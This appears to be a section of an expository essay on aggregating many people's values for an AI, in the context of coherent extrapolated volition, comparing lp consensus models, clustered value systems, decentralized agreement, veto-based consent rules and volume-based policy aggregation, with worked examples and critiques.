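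For the judgements, p = ∞ often fails to give a definite answer. The most disputed entry is how permissiveness judges adoption, where countries range from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. No consensus can be closer than about 0.775 to both. Once the model has put this entry at the midpoint, it has achieved the smallest possible maximum gap, and every other entry can take any value that keeps all countries within 0.775. The published country figures imply these ranges, to two decimal places:

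| Judgement | Lowest and highest country | Allowed at p = ∞ | 2022 result | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, under permissiveness | −0.85, 0.70 | −0.08 only | −0.077 | −0.077 |
| Adoption, under religiosity | −0.83, 0.54 | −0.24 to −0.06 | −0.158 | −0.148 |
| Divorce, under religiosity | −0.50, 0.56 | −0.22 to 0.28 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Divorce, under permissiveness | −0.45, 0.76 | −0.02 to 0.33 | 0.234 | 0.159 |

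The two papers apply the same rule to the same survey, but their results match exactly only on the most disputed entry. Their values for divorce under permissiveness differ by 0.075, and both are correct under the rule. Under religiosity, the consensus is that divorce is acceptable, but a negative number, meaning unacceptable, would have satisfied the rule equally well.

### Is p = 1 utilitarian?

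Lera-Leri and colleagues call p "the ethical principle". They describe p = 1 as utilitarian, giving maximum utility, and p = ∞ as egalitarian, giving maximum fairness. The labels come from earlier work on group decisions, where they have varied. González-Pachón and Romero (2011), in *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario*, used the terms majority principle and respect for minorities. Their later *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (2016) derived principles named after the three from the same family of distances. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (2024), which combines several such distances, associates Bentham with "maximum freedom" instead of maximum utility.

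The three-person example shows how well the labels fit. Suppose that the utilities of Ana, Ben and Chloe are their judgements of the three futures under a single value. With equal weights, the consensus judgements are:

| p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | anything from 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 |

The first row repeats the views of Ana and Ben. At p = 1, the consensus for each entry is its median, because the total distance is smallest when half the weight lies on either side. With three people, two who agree always determine the median, however strongly the third feels.

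The second row is the totals (2, 1.9 and 1) divided by three, so it ranks the futures exactly as adding utilities does. The utilitarian label therefore fits p = 2 better than p = 1. The difference becomes clear if Ana and Ben have half as much at stake, and so judge A at 0.5, B at 0.35 and C at 0, while Chloe's judgements remain 0, 0.5 and 1. The totals are now 1 for A, 1.2 for B and 1 for C, so a utilitarian would choose B. The medians are 0.5, 0.35 and 0, so A still ranks first under p = 1.

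Setting p = 1 gives the median, which maximises total utility if each person's utility is minus the distance between their own table and the consensus table. But this measures how much people agree with a document, while CEV is about what happens to them when an AI acts on it, so "majority principle" is the more accurate name.

The egalitarian label has similar problems. Maximin picks B for these three people, but the model at p = ∞ can rank B first or last. It puts A and C at 0.5, since opinion on each ranges from 0 to 1, and allows B any value within 0.5 of everyone's judgement, which means anything from 0.2 to 1. One reasonable way to break the tie is to take the limit of the answers for finite p as p increases. In that limit B is at 0.6, midway between its lowest and highest judgements of 0.5 and 0.7, and so comes first. The 2024 European results lie close to the corresponding midpoints,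 so a rule like this would at least make them reproducible.

Even with the tie broken, the rule at p = ∞ may not protect the person who disagrees most overall, because it minimises the largest gap in any single entry. Someone who is 0.5 away from the consensus on each of a hundred judgements has less influence than someone who is 0.6 away on one and agrees with it on the rest. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives a more general rule that measures the distance between each person's whole value system and the consensus, then applies p to those distances. At p = ∞, that version protects the person furthest from the consensus overall, which is closer to the idea behind maximin.

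Between the two ends, the choice of p can decide the outcome, but no ethical principle guides that choice. In the three-person example, A wins up to p ≈ 2.36 and B wins above that.

### Added options and hostile wishes

The model handles unwanted options better than a normalised sum, where adding future D changed the winner. Its scale is fixed in advance and each entry has its own consensus, so adding D doesn't change the numbers for A, B and C when p is finite and greater than 1.

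At p = ∞ the entries affect one another again. Suppose someone adds a future that Ana judges at −1 and Chloe at 1. The smallest possible maximum gap rises from 0.5 to 1, and A and C, which had been fixed at 0.5, can now be anywhere from 0 to 1. One very divisive option, even an irrelevant one, leaves the consensus values of the others almost undetermined.

The fixed scale also limits threats. In the example of one hostile person among 100, the other 99 can't judge Hell lower than −1, and, as with Ku's rule, there is no disagreement point to exploit. At p = 2, the consensus judgement is 0.99 for the good future, about 0 for Surrender and −0.98 for Hell. But at p = ∞, the hostile person can make Hell count as neutral, because the consensus judgement is 0, the midpoint between −1 and 1.

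The cap on threats also limits how strongly people can express legitimate feelings. Someone who finds an action worse than another person's −1 can't record the difference, whether it is slight or a thousandfold. The common scale also involves an interpersonal comparison, since the model treats a gap of 0.2 as equally important whoever has it and whichever judgement it concerns. CEV was supposed to give more weight to strong wishes, but the model does this only to the extent that people use the scale in the same way.

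### 795 residents and an energy policy

The 2024 paper adds a study of individual people and a more explicit definition of a value system. A value system has four parts: the relevant values, the options people are choosing between, how each option bears on each value, and how the person ranks the values. The first two are the same for everyone, so the model merges only the last two.

Lera-Leri and colleagues used a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving it to residents, and explained their choices in writing. The consultation's designers identified five common values from these explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

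An existing method then estimated a value system for each of 795 participants. It starts from a table of ones and zeros showing which values are relevant to which policies, and corrects the table when a participant's explanations conflict with it. A value's importance is the number of points the participant gave to policies for which it is relevant. Suppose a participant gives six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. If cost-effectiveness is relevant to every policy they supported, it scores 100. If nature is relevant to all of those except the third, it scores 90. When two values tie, the method favours one that the participant mentioned.

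The model merged the rankings first. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place, and the other three values tied behind them. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness came first, with an average position of 2.14, and nature came second, with 2.53. At p = ∞, all five values ended up in position 3, so no value was more important than any other in the consensus.

The tables of relevance gave an even starker result:

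| p | Consensus on whether a value is relevant to a policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 for every value and every policy |
| 2 | The share of participants who treated it as relevant, from 0.004 to 0.452 |
| ∞ | 0.5 for every value and every policy |

The highest share, 45.2%, was for leadership as a reason to let the municipality take the lead. Since no share reached half, every median was 0, and the supposedly utilitarian consensus at p = 1 was that none of the five values is relevant to any of the six policies. At p = ∞ every entry was 0.5, because at least one of the 795 people had a 1 and at least one had a 0 for each entry. Both extremes lost nearly all the information in the participants' answers, and only the plain average kept it.

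Lera-Leri and colleagues compare p = 1 with p = ∞ by measuring the gaps that remain between individuals and the consensus. For the rankings, moving to p = ∞ cut the largest gap from 3 places to 2 and raised the average gap by up to 8%, which might be acceptable for the sake of including outliers. For the relevance tables, the largest gap fell from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap became about seven times as large. Everyone was then equally far from the consensus, and it was no help in choosing an energy policy.

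### Choosing p

The researchers suggest that a decision-maker start by finding the transition point, the value of p whose consensus is equally far from the results at p = 1 and p = ∞. This was about 3 in the Dutch study and between 2 and 3 in the European study. The transition point also differs between judgements and preferences, which is one reason to merge the two tables separately. With population weights in the 2022 paper, p = 2.5 was on the egalitarian side for judgements and slightly on the utilitarian side for preferences.

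This shows a decision-maker where a given p lies between the extremes in a particular set of data, but not which p to choose. Abia and colleagues suggest choosing p to suit the purpose, using the example of participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. A high p would give more support to a proposal to convert stairs into ramps, which matters enormously to a few people and little to most. But they also suggest p = 1 for an organiser who wants to under-represent a small group trying to undermine the process. Both groups are outliers, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them, so whoever sets p has to decide which kind of minority they expect.

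For future work, Lera-Leri and colleagues propose letting each person choose their own p. This would take some power away from the designers, but they would then need a rule for combining these choices, and the same question would arise about that rule.

### When people mean different things by security

Because people interpret values differently, the consensus can contain an interpretation that nobody holds. Abia and colleagues give the example of two people who both put security first, but one thinks widespread gun ownership promotes it and the other thinks strict gun control does. If they judge gun ownership at 1 and −1, every p above 1 gives a consensus of 0. In the merged value system, security is then the most important value and guns have no bearing on it, which both people would reject. At p = 1, any number from −1 to 1 is an equally good consensus, and adding a third person who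 agrees with one of the two would make their shared judgement the consensus.

Merging the two tables separately can cause a worse problem. Suppose that an AI scores an action by multiplying its judgement under each value by the importance of that value and adding the results. Two people are considering a new law:

| | Importance of security | Importance of liberty | Law's effect on security | Law's effect on liberty | Score |
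|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Consensus | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both people support the law because each thinks it promotes the value they care about most, but the consensus value system weighs against it. With two equally weighted people, this happens for every p above 1, since the consensus is always the midpoint. An AI that used the merged value system this way would violate the Pareto condition, one of the few requirements that nearly everybody accepts. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids this because it merges people's final evaluations and ignores their reasons.

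Abia and colleagues note that Lera-Leri and colleagues designed their method to be computationally feasible and didn't study its formal properties, so it is hard to know which uses it suits. They discuss several possible repairs, including their own proposal, minimal decision divergence, which compares value systems by the actions they recommend. The consensus would be the value system whose preferences among actions differ least from those of the individuals. It then couldn't oppose a law that both people want. The method becomes harder to compute as the number of actions grows, and an AI that chooses among whole futures would have a very long list. For long lists, Abia and colleagues would use a sample.

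Another fix is to divide a disputed value into several, such as public security and private security, and let people rank those instead. This works when the dispute comes from using one word for two concerns, but less well when people agree on what security is and disagree about whether guns provide it.

A third is to leave a value out of the consensus if people's judgements of actions under it vary too widely. The resulting value system would be incomplete, covering only what people can reconcile. This is the closest of the three to Yudkowsky's idea of coherence, since it lets the AI abstain where people diverge. The original model always fills in every entry, so a 0 might mean that nobody cares or that half the population is strongly in favour and half strongly against. The model also produces one consensus for the whole population, which its members have no way to reject, as *Decentralized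 Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Present values and factual mistakes

Like Goertzel's proposal, the ℓp model works with the values people have now, though the mathematics doesn't require this. In the notation used for CEV, the model is a version of the merging rule F, and its inputs v₁, …, vₙ could be extrapolated value systems if anyone knew how to obtain them. But those value systems would all have to refer to a shared list of values and actions, and people who had reflected for a long time might care about things that aren't on any present list.

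The survey data are also an imperfect measure of people's present values. Georgia's 0.94 is the proportion of respondents who consider religion important, but the model uses it as the strength of a single preference. A country where almost everyone is mildly religious would get the same number as one where almost everyone is devout. Building a value system from one person's answers, as the Dutch study does, would avoid this confusion, although the importance of each value in that study is inferred from how people allocated their points.

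Using present values matters most where judgements rest on beliefs about facts. Whether gun ownership makes people safer is at least partly an empirical question. If one of the two people who disagree about it is wrong, extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense would correct the mistake before merging, and the two might then give similar judgements. In the ℓp model, the mistaken judgement counts as a value like any other, and at any p above 1 the result is halfway between the correct judgement and the mistaken one. Goertzel's criteria include evidence for the beliefs in the final gobs, so his version would at least count the mistake against the compromise.

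## Several value systems instead of one

The Dutch energy study merged 795 people's values into a consensus, but the consensus didn't help in choosing a policy at either end of the ℓp scale. An alternative is to sort people into groups and give each group its own value system. This describes people's values more accurately, but an AI that acts for everybody still has to choose among the groups' value systems.

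### Shared meanings, different weights

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) models people as sharing a grounding, which scores every option on every value, and differing only in how much each value matters to them. In the study, the options are train journeys and the values are time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The model assumes, for example, that everyone agrees which journey is more comfortable and that people differ only in how much they care about comfort.

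Let A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e) be the scores of option e on the m values. A person has positive weights w₁, …, wₘ that add up to 1, and rates the option at

w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e).

A society's value system consists of one grounding, a short list of weightings, and an assignment of each person to one weighting. People with the same weighting form a group.

A shared grounding rules out disputes like the one over whether guns promote security. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues grant that people in multicultural societies may not share one. Even when people do, the exact scores matter. Suppose that route X scores 1 for speed and 0 for comfort, route Y scores 0 and 1, and route Z lies between them on both. Someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If Z scores 0.3 on each value, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort reproduce this order. If Z scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for comfort, no weights can,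 because Z's weighted total always falls between those of X and Y. Both groundings fit everything the person said about speed and comfort separately.

The model uses three measures of quality:

- **Coherence** is the share of people's judgements about single values that the grounding reproduces.
- **Representativeness** is the share of a person's choices that their group's weighting predicts, averaged over everyone.
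- **Conciseness** is how often the two most similar groups disagree about which of two options is better.

More groups make it easier to represent people, and in the limit everyone has their own group. Conciseness is lower when groups nearly duplicate each other. Among groundings with the highest coherence, the researchers look for the grouping that maximises conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness).

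### How the algorithm finds the groups

The input is a set of comparisons in which a person picks one of two options, along with similar comparisons for each value. The algorithm turns scores into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry model, where A(e) is the option's total score:

probability of choosing e over f = exp(A(e)) / [exp(A(e)) + exp(A(f))].

It then works as follows:

1. It creates several candidate solutions with random weights and random neural networks for the grounding.

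2. It picks a candidate, favouring good ones, and assigns each person to the group whose weighting best predicts their choices.

3. It adjusts the weights and networks so that they predict members' choices better and push the two most similar groups apart. A penalty grows whenever the grounding contradicts the comparisons on single values.

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, a procedure called expectation–maximisation.

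5. It sometimes mutates a candidate before improving it, by adding or deleting a group and disturbing the numbers at random. This helps it escape solutions that only small changes cannot improve.

The researchers set the maximum number of groups in advance. The algorithm always used that maximum, so the researchers in effect decided how many value systems the society had.

### 388 train travellers

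The data came from a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The journeys differed in duration, price, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers defined comfort themselves rather than asking the travellers what it meant to them. They counted a journey as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one journey had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the grounding could rank either as more comfortable. Its coherence of 1 shows only that it learned the researchers' definitions.

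A single value system predicted 80.7% of choices and put nearly all its weight on comfort. Two groups raised this to 81.5%, and three to 84.5%:

| Group | Travellers | Largest weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

These figures are averages over ten runs. Two groups scored best on the researchers' own criterion, but the researchers preferred three because the gain in representativeness was more noticeable. That gain is still modest, about one more correct prediction for every three travellers.

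One baseline fitted the grounding first and then a single weighting. It predicted only 75.0% of choices, so learning both together helped. Another baseline dropped the three values and fitted one unrestricted function to everybody's choices, reaching 96.4%. Some of that accuracy may be overfitting, since each traveller compared different journeys. But the result suggests that much of the apparent disagreement comes from forcing preferences into a weighted sum of three simple values rather than from differences between people.

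The groups did match facts that the algorithm was not given. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group and 9% of the whole sample. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group (about six people) and 8% of the sample. But the same traveller may want speed on a business trip and a low fare on a Saturday, so the groups may partly reflect people's circumstances on the day rather than the more lasting values that extrapolation in CEV is meant to find.

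A successor, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), presents an algorithm that learns a policy for each group as well as a weighting. The algorithm learns from people's comparisons of whole courses of action, including ones that the current policies produce. In a fire-fighting test with 15 simulated people who held five value systems, it found four or five groups and matched 96.8% of preferences, compared with 91.5% for the 2025 algorithm. In a driving test with 28 simulated people who held 14 value systems, it found between four and six groups and matched 90.8%, compared with 77.1%.

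Two groups with different value systems sometimes ended up with the same policy. The researchers list this as a limitation, but it would make merging values easier, because people who want the same action for different reasons don't need to compromise.

### Agreement without a central aggregator

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues objected that the ℓp model gives people no way to reject its consensus. In their own model, groups form through contact between individuals. Each person starts with a table of judgements and a set of weights, and has a limit on how much difference they will tolerate in each. The model links two people if their tables and weights differ by less than the stricter person's limits.

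Everyone then adjusts their numbers repeatedly. At each step, a person moves a little towards the people they are linked to and is pulled back towards their original position. This pull weakens over time, so linked people can converge. The links change after each step, so people who have drifted apart lose their link and people who have come closer can gain one. Those who remain linked, directly or through others, form a group and reach the same value system without a central computer needing to hold everyone's values.

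Within a group, the result for each judgement is a weighted average, as in the ℓp model with p = 2. A person who gives a value a weight of ω has an influence of 1/(1 − ω)² on judgements under that value. In the paper's example, four friends rate a private car for safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four ended up in one group, the agreed rating would be 3.05 instead of the plain average of 3.5. The second friend, who cares most about safety, has four times the influence of the first.

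This gives strong feelings some of the influence they are meant to have under CEV, but does little to limit it. Someone who gave safety a weight of 0.9 would have 64 times the first friend's influence, so people would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

The limits also protect people less than they seem to, because the updating rule applies them to the differences between linked people's current positions, not to how far anyone has moved from where they started. Suppose five people with equal weights rate something at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each tolerates a difference of 1.1. Each is linked to the next, and all five converge on 3. The first and last have moved by 2, nearly twice the difference they said they would tolerate.

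### Eight groups and six energy policies

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the Dutch energy consultation, this time with 876 participants. They gave everyone the same limits, based on how far apart participants were, instead of asking people for their own. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with a single member. As the limits were loosened, the number of groups fell to eight, then three, then one.

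They compared the results with the ℓp consensus at p = 1 and p = ∞. Setting p = 1 left some participants very badly represented. Setting p = ∞ narrowed the differences between participants, but most were worse off than under the new method. The comparison favours the new method because several value systems will nearly always fit people better than one, and because the score was the same utility function that the new method maximises.

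The researchers preferred the version with eight groups and worked out how each group would rank the six policies. Every policy came first or tied for first in at least one group, and last or tied for last in another. For example, making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first in one group and last in another. The municipality would therefore know much more about its residents but would have no policy that every group ranked highly.

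A second test used the European Values Study, now with 36 countries. Medium limits produced two groups, one of mostly Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, and the other of mostly Western European countries. One group judged adoption by same-sex couples at −0.62 under religiosity and −0.38 under permissiveness, and the other at 0.11 and 0.32. A single consensus near zero would describe neither group. The paper attributes the favourable judgements to the more religious group, but this looks like a labelling error, because in the earlier country data Azerbaijan was the most opposed and Iceland the most in favour.

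Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if the groups live apart. This could work for residents who want to generate their own energy, but not for deciding whether the whole municipality should supply the rest of the country.

### Which options society can accept

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of output, a set of options that society consents to. The set can contain every option, a few, or none. Each person ranks the options and states which ones they find acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

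Their preferred rule for the first two problems is the approval-weighted veto core. A coalition S can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and

(number of people in S) / (number who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that all of S prefer to it).

An option that nobody accepts is blocked automatically. The rule guarantees that at least half the population accepts each surviving option. It also lets a united minority of s people out of n block up to a fraction s/(n − s) of the options, whatever everyone else reports. For example, a united tenth of the population can block the one-ninth of the options it likes least, and a united third can block half.

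Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each accept any future worth at least 0.5 to them. Ana and Ben accept A, but Chloe objects and prefers both other futures to it. The left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so she can block A. Ana and Ben can block C. Everyone accepts B, so it is the only future with society's consent. Now suppose each person accepts only their favourite. Chloe can still block A, Ana and Ben can still block C, and nobody accepts B, so no future has society's consent, although the utilities have not changed.

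Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, and in 37 of 60 cases about allocating kidneys, simple majority acceptance let through an option that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 of the 319 cases and all 60 kidney cases, a related rule that protects minorities but sets no minimum level of support let through options that most people rejected. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake in any dataset.

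For the third problem, they add a test based on majority comparisons. If everyone accepts some option, only options that everyone accepts pass. Everyone accepted at least one option in 175 of the 319 cases about AI responses. People can evidently agree on an acceptable answer quite often, but Armstrong, writing about CEV, doubted whether such agreement would extend from everyday decisions to whole futures.

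The approach resembles CEV's instruction to act only on wishes that cohere, and makes part of it precise. As in CEV, preventing something takes less agreement than permitting it. But consent is weaker than a shared wish. An option that 51% accept can survive if the other 49% object for different reasons, whereas Yudkowsky would want an AI to leave such a matter alone. Dong and colleagues do not know of a natural rule that combines similar protection for minorities with a two-thirds threshold.

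The list would also have to include leaving the matter alone, and people could block that option too. If people block every option, the AI still has to do something, even if that means switching itself off. If several options remain, Dong and colleagues leave the final choice to a later decision.

The rule ignores how much worse one option is than another, so threats of the kind that distort bargaining have no direct effect. With 99 ordinary people and one who wants Hell for the rest, it permits only the good future, however terrible Hell is. But if the list of options also contains Surrender and 98 versions of Hell, the hostile person prefers 99% of the options to the good future and can block it. The other 99 people block everything else, so the rule permits nothing. Adding future D, which nobody accepts, to the three-person example has a milder effect. Chloe then prefers only half the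 options to A, so she can no longer block A without relying on the test for clearly better options. An AI considering every possible future would need a defensible way to count them.

### The case against a single consensus

Pluralists argue that a single merged value system is a bad goal even if someone can calculate it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) starts from the economic theory of principals, the people on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI has many principals, who want different things. As their number grows, the set of specific preferences they all share shrinks towards nothing. Only abstractions such as justice and welfare remain, and these are too vague to guide an AI's actions.

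Averaging avoids an empty answer, but LaCroix says that training AI on average human preferences "effectively erases diversity by smoothing over legitimate differences". A system can suit one principal and fail another, so he thinks it makes no sense to call a general-purpose AI aligned without saying with whom. He wants institutions to manage the conflict over time, with ways for affected people to contest decisions. He says companies have reasons to prefer one consistent product, but he does not claim that every method of combining feedback erases disagreement.

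His objection is strong against the ℓp consensus, where a 0 can hide a population split into two opposed halves. It is weaker against CEV, which was supposed to abstain when people remain divided after extrapolation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) rejects CEV on more basic grounds, because the paper does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

Another version of the argument concerns values within one person. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, there is no correct way to weight them. Clustering models, which sort people into groups, do not answer this objection because they still give each group a weighted sum of values.

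Giving each person an AI that shares their outlook doesn't necessarily help them either. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that an assistant that agrees with every user can perfectly reflect a population's diversity overall without ever showing any individual user a different view. They want AI to make conflicts between values visible and to change its position for good reasons, not under pressure. They still consider aggregation necessary but incomplete.

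### One timetable for everyone

Two value systems describe Ana, Ben and Chloe perfectly, one for Ana and Ben and one for Chloe, but all three must live in the same future. Whenever the actions of CEV's AI affect everybody, it has to choose one outcome for all of them, just as a railway can run only one timetable even if a journey planner recommends a comfortable train to one traveller and a cheap one to another.

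*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports an argument that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders, and describes recent work that lets stakeholders set their own targets. Separate AIs would still act in the same world. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes how systems with separate objectives cause effects that none of those objectives takes into account, because each system adapts to surroundings that the others are changing. If Chloe's AI worked towards C while another worked towards A, the result would depend on which was more powerful or on a bargain between them. Whether to allow such systems to operate is also a decision for everyone, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats it as one, with collectively chosen standards that a finished system must meet before deployment.

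Pluralists can fairly reply that many matters, such as pizza toppings, do not need a common answer. *Position* (2026), which proposes aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, would let systems adapt to different values only above a fixed minimum standard. This division is sensible, but people disagree about where the minimum lies, and it has to be the same for every group.

For matters that do need one answer, the groups' value systems become the inputs to another aggregation rule. MaxMin-RLHF, the method from which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues took their grouping procedure, trains a single policy from such groups. Designers must then decide how much each group counts. Averaging the Swiss groups' weights gives quite different results depending on that choice:

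| How groups count | Comfort | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of members | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Equally | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Weighting groups by size gives the 38 travellers who care about cost little influence. Weighting groups equally gives each of them about seven times as much influence as a traveller in the comfort group, and it makes the result depend on how many groups the designers allowed. If the algorithm split the cost group in two, those travellers' combined share of the vote would rise from a third to a half.

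An AI could instead act only where every group agrees, which is closer to CEV. In the Swiss results, all three groups agree on at most 36% of the choices. Any two groups disagree on at least 43% of them, and every split is two against one, so it counts as a disagreement for two of the three pairs. The groups must therefore split on at least 64% of the choices. Surveys of this kind usually ask about difficult trade-offs, so the 36% limit probably understates agreement in ordinary life, but difficult trade-offs are also where an AI would most need guidance.

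## Voting rules applied to AI policies and to preference training

AI researchers have used voting theory in two ways. Some have designed rules for choosing one policy that affects everyone, as a CEV would have to. Others have shown that companies already hold a kind of election when they train language models on human judgements, usually without having chosen the voting rule.

### Measuring a policy by the share of policies it beats

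In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider an AI in a world with a finite number of states. In each state the AI chooses an action, which affects which state comes next. Everyone agrees on how the world works, but each person has their own reward function, which assigns a number to every combination of state and action. Each person prefers policies that earn them more reward on average.

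The result of summing people's rewards, like that of summing their utilities, depends on arbitrary scales, and an AI that learns the rewards by watching people can't recover those scales. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use only each person's ranking of the policies.

The obstacle is the length of the ranking. One of their experiments has 243 states and six actions, which allows more than 10¹⁸⁹ policies even if the AI never acts at random. They avoid listing policies by measuring volume:

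1. They describe each policy by how often the AI takes each action in each state. These frequencies add up to 1.

2. The frequencies must obey a few linear constraints, such as entering each state as often as leaving it. All the possible lists of frequencies therefore form a solid with flat faces, the occupancy polytope.

3. A policy's value to a person is each frequency times the matching reward, added up. The policies that this person ranks below a given one all lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid.

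4. The policy's standing with that person is the share of the volume on that side. This is also the chance that the person would prefer it to a policy picked at random.

If the world of Ana, Ben and Chloe has one state and three actions, A, B and C, the policies are lotteries over the three futures, and the solid is a triangle with a future at each corner. A lottery that gives A probability a and B probability b is worth a + 0.7b to Ana. The lotteries worth less than 0.7 to her fill 70% of the triangle, so she prefers B to 70% of all lotteries. Ben does too, while Chloe prefers B to 50% of them. Doubling Chloe's utilities doesn't change these percentages, although it made B win when the rule added utilities.

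### Voting, vetoing and fairness with volumes

Many voting rules depend only on how many options each person ranks below a given one, and volume can replace that count. In an ordinary Borda count over m options, each person gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. In the volume version, a policy's score is the sum of its shares. A scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, B scores 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.9 and C scores 1. No lottery scores higher than 2, so A wins.

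Quantile fairness instead maximizes a policy's smallest share. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always beats at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies for every person at once. Their proof uses the policy at the solid's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so this policy meets the guarantee whatever people want. The 1/e guarantee is twice the corresponding one for dividing indivisible goods, which also depends on an unproved conjecture.

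With one state and three actions, the guarantee rises to 4/9, and no higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose each of three people dislikes a different action and is indifferent between the other two. Every lottery gives at least one person's disliked action a probability of at least 1/3, and that person prefers the lottery to at most 4/9 of all lotteries. In the paper's example, each person instead wants a different action. That allows a share of 5/9, so the example doesn't prove that 4/9 is the limit, but reversing the preferences, as above, fixes it.

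The centre of gravity does not depend on people's preferences, so it is only a fallback. To do better, the algorithm picks a target share, uses linear programming to check whether some policy reaches it for everyone, then raises the target if one does and lowers it if none does. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the search ends at a lottery with a 91% chance of B and a 9% chance of C, which each of them prefers to 58% of lotteries.

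The proportional veto core gives every group veto power in proportion to its size, so 60% of people can jointly rule out 60% of policies. It is related to the veto rule that Dong and colleagues applied to lists of options. Alamdari and colleagues show that some policy always survives, up to a small tolerance, and that a simple procedure finds one. People take turns removing the part of the solid they like least, each removing an equal volume, and the AI picks from what is left. The order of turns greatly affects the result, which is about 98% B and 2% C if Chloe goes last, but about 82% B and 18% A if Ana or Ben does.

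### Unwanted options and hostile wishes

Using volume removes the dependence on scales, but the result still depends on unwanted options. Suppose we add future D, which is worth −1 to Ana and Ben and 0 to Chloe. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and many of the new lotteries give D a substantial chance. B now beats 95.5% of lotteries for Ana and Ben and 75% for Chloe. Its Borda score is 2.66, while A's is still 2, and the overall winner is a lottery with a 97% chance of B. Adding D gives A and B nearly the same score for Ana and Ben, so Chloe's preference decides between them. Describing the same future as two actions would also change the volumes, much as splitting an outcome changed the result of Ku's rule.

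The rules also respond very differently to hostility. Recall the 99 ordinary people and the one hostile person, who wants Hell for the rest but would settle for Surrender. The efficient results are:

| Rule | Ana, Ben and Chloe | 99 people and one hostile person |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A | Good |
| Proportional veto core | at least 82% B | at least 14% Surrender |
| Quantile fairness | 91% B, 9% C | 82% Surrender, 18% Hell |

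Making Hell worse barely changes the last column, because rankings don't show how bad it is. But quantile fairness gives one hostile person as much protection as the other 99 put together, which leads to an 18% chance of Hell. None of the bargaining rules gave Hell any chance in this example. This is a serious weakness of quantile fairness, the rule that Alamdari and colleagues found most appealing in their experiments. The Borda count is much less affected by lone fanatics, but it gives Chloe nothing.

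### What a computer can find

Fair policies are easier to find than popular ones. The plurality winner is the policy that is ideal for the most people. Finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that even approximating it well is hard. Their proof uses a network of people in which each link represents a state of the world where the two linked people want opposite actions. A policy can be ideal for everyone in a group only if no two members are linked, and finding the largest such group is a well-known hard problem.

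In a milder version, each person approves any policy that they prefer to a share α of all policies. For α up to 1/e, there is a policy that everyone approves, and an algorithm can find it quickly if it can measure volumes. Above 7/8, the problem is NP-hard again. Whether the volume-based Borda count is also hard is an open question, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect that it is. They show that a policy that beats a share q of all policies by each person's preferences has at least a fraction q of the best possible Borda score, so the quantile algorithm also approximately solves the Borda problem.

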